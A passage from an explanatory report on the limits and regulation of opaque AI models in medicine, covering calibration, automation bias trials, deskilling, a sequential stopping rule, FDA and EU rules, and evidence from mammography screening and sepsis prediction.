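The calibration cases and the new case must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 moles is equally likely. A new camera or a different group of patients can break this condition. It broke for Kang and colleagues, whose 90% sets covered only 87% of later crystals. The output doesn't show when the condition fails.

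Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases. Suppose the model gives both diagnoses for half of 1,000 moles, so it can't be wrong about those. All 100 permitted errors could then fall among the 500 moles with a single diagnosis, and 20% of those diagnoses would be wrong. The errors could also include every melanoma, since melanomas make up only 2% of the moles. To prevent this, the clinic can calibrate on melanomas separately, but it needs at least 99 melanomas for calibration to guarantee 99% coverage of them.

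### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Abstention fails when the model is confident and wrong, which can easily happen with cases unlike its training data. The mole network can only answer "melanoma" or "benign", and the two probabilities must add up to 100%, even when the photograph shows a rare skin cancer that was missing from its training data.

The formula for the probability makes this worse. In the simplest classifiers, and in the last layer of many networks, it is

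p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a weighted sum of the input's features. Training places the boundary between the two classes at z = 0. Moving an input further from the boundary increases z, whether or not there were any training cases in that region. At z = 3 the probability is 95%, and at z = 6 it is 99.8%. An extreme input can therefore get a more confident answer than a typical one.

Suppose that 10 of the 600 most confident cases in the table of 1,000 are unfamiliar, and that the model gets 5 of those 10 wrong. The 600 cases then contain about 11 errors instead of 6, and a cut-off of 0.98 refers none of the 600.

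Some developers train several models and refer a case when the models disagree. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (Amirian, Dale and colleagues, 2025) warns that the amount of disagreement may reflect how stable the modelling method is rather than how uncertain the data are. Models trained on the same cases can also agree on a wrong answer.

Checking the input itself is safer than relying on the model's confidence. Software can measure how far a new case is from the nearest training cases and refer it to a person if it is too distant. This check won't catch errors that occur when a shortcut the model learned stops working on images that look ordinary.

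### Whether people catch wrong advice

Human review is often supposed to catch the errors that remain. Several recent trials tested this as Jabbour and colleagues did, by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half were offered error-free advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

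Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Sánchez notes that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

A real model would be wrong in far fewer than half of cases. If it gave wrong advice in 2% of cases, a 28-point drop in those cases would lower the average score by about 0.6 points, and good advice in the other cases could easily make up for that. These trials measure how easily wrong advice misleads doctors, but they don't measure how much harm a particular model would do.

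*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant in 260 simulated consultations held by 13 family doctors. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the 38.8% figure means many of these mistakes would have happened without the assistant. One of the three authors works for the company that makes it.

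In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time the experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

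Reviewers have particular trouble catching cases that the AI fails to flag. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 mammograms with and without an AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the same readers handled the AI's false alarms well. The study was small and included an unusually large number of errors, but it is a reason not to count on reviewers to find cases the AI misses.

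Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's recommendation reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of 104 cases. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

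### Whether doctors lose skill

Review also depends on doctors keeping the skills to notice errors. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises, examined colonoscopies at four centres that had introduced AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or other changes over those months may explain the drop.

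Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

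Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian study would also have missed a decline limited to growths smaller than 5 mm.

A hospital should therefore keep measuring how well its doctors do without the model. If their skill declines, they will catch fewer of its errors, and switching it off will leave patients worse off than the original comparison suggested.

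### What makes human review real

A law or hospital policy can require a person to approve every output, but the approval means little if she can't realistically disagree.

A reviewer needs enough time to check the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a written report, a hospital should expect reviewers to accept too many outputs.

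A doctor who checks a model's output needs information that didn't come from the model. Ideally she examines the patient and records her own opinion before she sees the output. If she only sees the photograph the model used, with the model's answer already on it, her opinion isn't independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' performance improved when they got background information on the patient that the AI didn't have.

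Reviewers who have the authority to overrule the model also need protection from blame. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases about missed diagnoses. It warns that radiologists who miss something could be worse off if AI was involved. Reviewers who fear being blamed may defer to the model even when they disagree with it.

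Finally, the reviewer has to see enough errors to stay alert. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases and she reviews 20 a day, she will see one error every ten working weeks on average. The hospital can add known errors to her work, say one in every 50 cases, and correct them before they affect anyone's care. This also measures how many errors she catches. If she catches 80 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, at least for errors like the planted ones.

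Warning doctors when a model's advice may be unreliable may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors got wrong advice from ChatGPT in three of six cases. Some of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic lights will help less with errors that all the language models share.

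### Staged release

In a staged release, a hospital first runs the model silently, without letting it affect anyone's care, then uses it for a few patients, and expands its use only if the results are good. Google's mammography system, for example, had done well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. But when researchers ran it silently at 12 sites, they found that the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system needed new thresholds.

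By contrast, hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis-prediction model from the company Epic before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in an outside test on 38,455 hospitalisations, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, which made these error rates hard for them to notice.

### A worked stopping rule

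Once the model affects patients, the hospital needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when to stop using it, because people who have invested in a model can usually find a reason to wait for more data. Testing for a significant rise at every monthly meeting isn't a good rule, since each test is another chance to stop a good model by accident.

Suppose a dermatologist misses a melanoma once in 1,000 moles and the clinic accepts the same rate from the network. It wants to stop if the rate is three in 1,000. One suitable method is a version of the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The clinic starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each mole with a known outcome:

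- After a missed melanoma, multiply the score by 3, because a miss is three times as likely at the bad rate (0.003/0.001).
- After any other result, multiply the score by 0.998, which is 0.997/0.999.
- Stop using the network if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is one in 1,000, the score's expected value stays at 1 (0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998). A score that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The clinic can therefore check the score as often as it likes, with at most a 5% chance of ever stopping an acceptable network. In practice, the rule works like this:

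| Stop at this missed melanoma | If it occurs within about |
|---|---|
| 3rd | 150 moles |
| 4th | 700 moles |
| 5th | 1,250 moles |
| 6th | 1,800 moles |
| 8th | 2,900 moles |

If the true rate is three in 1,000, the clinic will stop after about 2,600 moles on average, and the network will have missed about eight melanomas by then. Stopping at a score of 5 instead of 20 reduces this to about 1,500 moles and four or five missed melanomas, but the chance of stopping an acceptable network could be as high as 20%. Smaller problems take much longer to find. If the true rate is two in 1,000, the original rule needs about 17,000 moles.

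These figures assume that the clinic learns of each miss immediately. If the clinic learns of misses a year late and the network assesses 1,000 moles a month, the network will miss another 36 melanomas in that year at the bad rate. Limiting it to 100 moles a month reduces this to about four, but collecting 2,600 cases then takes more than two years. The clinic should also watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as a change in the share of moles flagged or more disagreement with the dermatologist, and pause the network while investigating them.

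The written rule should name someone who can stop the network without the vendor's permission and say who will take over the work. When the vendor installs a new version, the score goes back to 1 and the clinic returns to the silent stage.

The same method works for rarer failures but takes more cases. If the acceptable rate is one in 100,000 and the bad rate is three in 100,000, the clinic needs about 260,000 cases on average before it stops, and about eight of them will be severe failures. A stopping rule therefore cannot protect against a failure that must not happen even once.

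## What regulators forbid, restrict and allow

Hospitals and drug companies aren't entirely free to choose their own restrictions, because regulators in the United States and Europe have written rules for models in medicine and drug manufacturing. These rules differ considerably in how they account for stakes and opacity.

### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises doctors. In the text published by govinfo, the US government's document service, software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

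1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

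Accuracy isn't one of the conditions, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time could still fail them if the doctor can't see what its advice is based on.

The mole network doesn't qualify for the exemption because it analyses images. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on the exemption, describes very similar software, which calculates the fractal dimension of a skin lesion (a measure of its irregularity) and identifies the lesion as malignant or benign. That software is still a device even though a doctor might be able to follow the calculation, so an interpretable model gets no advantage if it analyses images.

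### What the doctor has to be able to review

For other software, where opacity matters more, the FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm in plain language, along with the data behind it and its validation results. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or secret.

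One of the FDA's examples is a model that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written report. It was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. Doctors have time to study the evidence because the decision isn't urgent, but the model still fails the FDA's test. Its developers don't adequately disclose the inputs or say how the training and validation cases differ, and the doctor can't tell which variables most influenced a recommendation.

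The requirements a black box would have to meet are less clear. The vendor of the mammogram model could publish the missing details about the data and add a SHAP report listing the most influential variables. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of the advice, but it doesn't mention testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A black box with a clear but misleading explanation might therefore qualify.

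The law firm Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how AI products could meet the conditions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) think the FDA now expects less detailed disclosures than in its 2022 guidance. They call this a welcome change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, though it also leaves the doctor with less to check.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

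Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA still thinks such software fails the test. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples show where the limits are:

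| Software | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guidelines | Exempt | The doctor can review the basis |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | One output, but not urgent and from accepted inputs |
| Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours from the same inputs | Device | Urgent |
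| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Urgent, and gives a specific diagnosis |

The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because it considers a doctor in a hurry unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Rosbach's experiment with pathologists only partly supported this claim.

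This rule also applies to interpretable models. A five-item sepsis score that any nurse could add up would still be a device if software used it to raise an alarm. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't define "time-critical" or "clinically appropriate", so a developer whose model predicts heart problems over the next month can't be sure how the agency would treat it.

Enforcement discretion is also less secure than an exemption, because the FDA can withdraw it. Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They think its oversight of low-risk software has sometimes been too conservative, but they also think risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients without proper validation.

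### Why failing the test isn't a ban

Software that fails the test is regulated as a device, but it can still be sold. *Classification of devices intended for human use*, another section of the same law, puts a device in class I if general controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. Class II devices need additional controls, and class III devices generally need FDA approval before sale. A model that no doctor can follow can be legal if its maker meets the requirements for its class, and one of the mammography tools described earlier had FDA approval.

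Under the exemption, Congress leaves the checking to doctors when they can review the basis for the advice, and the FDA checks the product when they can't. This makes sense if doctors do review the basis, but if they accept the advice without looking, nobody has checked it.

Under the statute, the stakes matter mainly in exceptions to the exemption. The government can withdraw the exemption from a type of software if using it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Officials must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, and whether doctors have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its recommendations. They must also publish their evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. The exemption doesn't limit the FDA's power over software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class.

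### Seven steps for AI evidence about drugs

Drug companies also use models to produce evidence for the FDA, for instance about which patients are likely to have a bad reaction. Between 2016 and January 2025, the FDA received more than 500 drug submissions with AI components. That month it proposed a way to judge such models in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The proposal covers evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery, so a chemist can use any black-box model to choose which compounds to make.

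The seven steps are:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in the third step depends on *model influence* (how much the decision relies on the model rather than other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how much harm a wrong decision would do). The FDA plots the two on a grid, and the risk rises as either increases. A company has to rate the consequence without considering how it will use the model, so it can't argue that a decision is less serious because the model is accurate.

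In the FDA's main example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict which participants are at low risk, based on their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those people home. The model's influence is high because the decision about who stays depends only on the model. The consequence is also high because someone wrongly sent home might not get proper treatment in time. The model therefore counts as high-risk, and the FDA may ask for all the information on its list and more.

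The FDA doesn't say how many cases a high-risk model has to get right, but the earlier rule of 3L/b gives a rough figure. If one missed reaction at home outweighs 1,000 avoided nights in hospital, the company needs about 3,000 participants whom the model rated low-risk and who had no reaction. It can include people from the earlier trials if the model wasn't trained on them, because those trials monitored everyone. But early trials often have only a few dozen or a few hundred participants, so the company may have to keep everyone in hospital for now.

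The FDA's other example shows how a company can lower a model's risk. Drug B is an injection sold in vials, and a camera system with an AI model checks how full each vial is. The consequence is high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the factory also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

The sample will almost certainly reveal a machine that underfills every vial. But if only 1% of the vials in a large batch are underfilled, a sample of 20 will contain none of them about 82% of the time, so the factory still relies mostly on the camera to catch that kind of fault.

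The FDA acknowledges that people may find it hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks the company to describe the model's inputs, structure and training data, and to explain why it chose that kind of model. The FDA based the first three steps partly on an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, so the grid doesn't give a black box a higher risk rating than a physical simulation with the same role.

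If the model is found inadequate in the last step, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test it more rigorously, add safeguards or change the modelling approach. If none of that is enough, the company has to change or drop the proposed use.

### Where the FDA's plans stand

In July 2026 the US health department still listed the FDA's framework as a draft, and companies don't have to follow it. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told her it was unclear who was now in charge of AI across the agency. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority.

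In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments by 19 October on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The paper outlines another possible way to rate risk on two axes. It also suggests assessing a model's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. This is close to the view that a hospital should trust a model, like a doctor, because of its record rather than because anyone can follow its reasoning.

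### Annex 22 and medicine factories

Annex 22 is a draft addition to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. It would keep adaptive, probabilistic and generative models out of critical uses, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in *Good manufacturing practice*. Critical uses are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

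An adaptive model keeps learning while the factory uses it. A probabilistic model, in the draft's sense, can give different outputs for the same input, as chatbots often do. A network that always gives the same photograph a 4% risk isn't probabilistic in this sense, even though its output is a probability.

A factory could therefore use an opaque network for Drug B's vials if the network's weights were fixed and its outputs repeatable. During testing, the system would have to record which features contributed to each result, using SHAP, LIME or heatmaps where appropriate, and staff would review whether those features made sense. The system would also log a confidence score for each result. If the score was very low, the factory would have to consider having the system return "undecided". The draft requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

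Explanations and confidence scores have the weaknesses described earlier, but staff would at least review the explanations while testing the model rather than while deciding about a single vial.

Excluding adaptive models from critical uses makes sense, because a clean test applies only to the version the factory tested. The case against models with variable outputs is weaker, because a factory can run each test case 100 times and count the failures, and it can set some generative models to give repeatable outputs.

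EMA is now reconsidering the exclusion. Responses to its 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency invited experts to a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open to the public, and the drafting group reviewed the experts' contributions in private on the second.

EMA asked the experts how a factory could validate an adaptive model and how reliably guardrails (controls around a model) could catch invented data or wrong recommendations. It also asked whether any critical decisions would remain too risky even with every combination of guardrails and human oversight. The trade publisher GMP Publishing described EMA as reassessing its position before the workshop. The agency expected the workshop to produce a report of the experts' input. Until EMA publishes a revised text, a manufacturer that builds a critical process around a generative model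 risks having to replace it.

### The AI Act's duties for medical models

The EU's AI Act applies to hospitals as well as developers. AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if European device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. This rule covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including the mole network. The Act also directly lists some health uses as high-risk, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

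A developer must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known limitations and any circumstances in which it could endanger health. The system doesn't have to be an interpretable model, so a developer could try to meet the duty with calibrated probabilities, clear test results and a warning about which patients to exclude.

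The Act also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The hospital must choose people with the necessary training and authority. These requirements are sensible, but in several of the trials described earlier, doctors followed wrong advice that they were free to reject.

The Act gives patients a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to uses that the Act lists directly, but not to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient whose melanoma the network missed therefore couldn't use this right to demand an explanation of the network's result.

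None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment has moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). European device law already applies.

### Two models for impurities in drugs

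Chemists have worked under a rule for opaque models for more than a decade. Making a drug can leave traces of other chemicals in it, and some of these are mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA and may cause cancer. ICH M7, an international guideline that regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan use, lets companies screen impurities with computer models instead of testing every one in the laboratory.

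The guideline calls for two models that predict the result of the Ames test, a standard laboratory test for mutations in bacteria. One model applies rules written by experts, such as a list of chemical groups known to react with DNA. The other learns statistical patterns from past test results. If neither model flags the impurity, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic without a laboratory test. An expert can review the predictions, which is especially useful when the models disagree.

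If either model flags the impurity, the company can run the Ames test, and a negative result overrides the prediction. Or it can skip the test and keep the impurity below a strict limit, usually 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug taken for life. That limit corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. The guideline allows more for shorter treatments and doesn't cover drugs for advanced cancer, where a small risk of another cancer years later matters much less.

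Requiring negative results from both models reduces the number of missed mutagens. Suppose each model misses 20% of mutagens and wrongly flags 15% of harmless impurities. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 4% of mutagens but wrongly flags about 28% of harmless impurities. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a false alarm leads to one laboratory test and a missed mutagen could give patients cancer. In practice, the models' errors overlap because their developers use much of the same published test data, so the pair will miss more than 4%.

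The guideline also expects both models to follow principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2004 for models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure:

- The model predicts a defined effect.
- Its algorithm is unambiguous.
- Its developers define the range of chemicals it can handle.
- They report how well it fits the data, how robust it is and how well it predicts.
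- They give a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

A neural network with fixed weights can meet the requirement for an unambiguous algorithm, because anyone who has the weights will get the same answer. A secret model meets it less easily, because outsiders can't check the algorithm. The words "if possible" mean that a model can be acceptable even if nobody can explain the chemistry behind its predictions.

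### What triggers each rule

| Rule | What leads to stricter treatment | What it requires because of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Images or signals, urgency, advice to patients, or advice whose basis doctors can't review | Regulation as a device |
| FDA's draft framework for drugs | High model influence or serious consequences | A description of the model and its development |
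| Draft Annex 22 | Critical uses, especially of models that keep learning or give variable outputs | Recorded explanations and confidence scores |
| EU AI Act | Devices that need outside assessment, and listed uses | Outputs that users can interpret, and human oversight |
| ICH M7 | A warning from either model | A rule-based model alongside the statistical one, and a mechanism if possible |

None of these rules bans a model just because people can't follow how it works. The US exemption comes closest to penalising opacity, but it only subjects opaque models to more regulation. Annex 22 comes closest to a ban, but it would exclude models because they change or give variable outputs, so it could allow a fixed network with millions of weights while excluding a readable model that kept learning.

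The rules also differ in when they consider the stakes. The FDA's framework for drugs starts with the stakes and calls for more evidence as they rise. ICH M7 settled most of the question in advance by setting an acceptable cancer risk for everyone who uses the guideline. The US exemption depends mainly on the kind of input and the time available, so software for a decision with terrible consequences can qualify if the decision is slow, but software for an urgent, minor decision can't. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, although doctors may use that estimate in deciding whether to operate.

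No regulator here requires a developer to build an interpretable model for comparison, as Rudin's weaker mandate would.

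## The steps applied to four clinical decisions

A hospital has to work through the steps itself for each decision that it wants a model to influence, because no regulator takes it through all of them. How far it gets depends on what it can later find out about the model's errors. If a screening programme misses a breast cancer, the cancer will often show up within a few years. But if doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts that she will die, nobody learns whether the model was wrong.

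### Reading screening mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, so the alternative to a model is a second expert. A false positive leads to more tests and some anxious weeks. A false negative can lead to an *interval cancer*, one diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. A programme can count its interval cancers, which makes this decision easier to judge than the other three.

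The MASAI trial, described earlier, did count them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. The results for cancers come mostly from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the workload figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues:

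| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% range of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so the trial met its aim. The result doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers, because the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference.

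The upper end of that range, an 18% rise, is the pessimistic case. It would mean about 0.32 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, while the AI saved about 915 readings per 1,000, so the programme would be accepting one extra interval cancer for every 2,900 readings saved. A programme with plenty of radiologists might refuse that trade, but one with long delays might accept it, since cancers also grow while mammograms wait to be read.

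The AI also found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the benefit is less clear. If all of these would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening round, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000. They fell by 0.2, and even allowing for chance, the fall was probably no more than 0.7. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have been diagnosed later, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis.

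The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the matter, because sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), and finding harmless cancers raises it too. Some of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they hadn't yet invaded the surrounding tissue and might never have. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without, and about half of the increase was high-grade, the more dangerous kind. The results for interval cancers are more hopeful. Fewer were invasive in the AI group (75 against 89), and fewer were large or advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, but the differences are what we would expect if the AI caught some dangerous cancers early.

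The trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, so its results include the effects of any shortcuts the software had learned and any bad advice the radiologists followed. If a shortcut had caused many missed cancers, they would have shown up as interval cancers in the AI group, which researchers could count without understanding how the software works.

But this answer applies only to the version the trial used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It was no better at flagging interval cancers, the ones radiologists had missed. The two versions gave the top score to 44.5% and 45.0% of those. Under the Swedish arrangement, only one radiologist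 would have read the mammograms for the other 55%. A programme that installs version 2.1 should check how many mammograms now score 10, because that determines both the workload and how many women get a second reader.

No interpretable model reads mammograms nearly as well as the software, so the second radiologist is the only serious alternative to it. The remaining radiologist reads every mammogram, but she is only a partial check on the software because she sees its advice. A programme might want to remove her too. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI acted as a third reader, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% range 0.93 to 1.04). But that figure covers only cancers found at screening, and MASAI's evidence on interval cancers comes from a programme that kept a radiologist on every case. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*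 advises against averaging the results of these two studies with those of a Korean one, because the three studies addressed different questions.

A programme like Sweden's can therefore adopt the version of the software that the trial tested, with one radiologist reading most women's mammograms and two reading those with the highest scores. The trial provides little evidence about what AI would add in a country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram.

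### Sepsis alerts

Treatment for sepsis has to start quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore use software to warn staff of sepsis before they would notice it themselves. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and may lead to needless antibiotics, but staff who get too many may start to ignore every alarm. An alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating brings almost no benefit, even though it counts as correct.

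In the outside test mentioned earlier, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the first version of Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (18%) and caught 843 cases. Only 183 of those patients had not already received timely antibiotics. Staff therefore had to deal with alerts for about 38 patients to find one whose treatment the model might have sped up.

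If each alert took a nurse ten minutes, those 38 would take a little over six hours, which most hospitals would gladly accept to save a life. The bigger problem is that about seven of every eight alerts were wrong, and a nurse who learns this may not hurry when an alert is right.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains most of the gap. Epic's developers used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria as well as diagnostic codes, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,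 said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a definition of sepsis that wasn't useful to hospitals or patients.

This model was a black box only because Epic kept it secret. It was a penalised logistic regression, which doctors could have read if Epic had published it. They might then have noticed that it used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its alerts may only have repeated what doctors already suspected.

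Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to follow, but it is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of cases:

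| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The ranges are wide because the hospitals differed so much. On a scale of 0 to 100, the threshold for detecting 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If the Michigan hospital had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients.

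The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model gave a useful warning in only about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

The alerts nurses see can be much less reliable than these figures suggest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently during 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They first used the common method of judging only each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the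 AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

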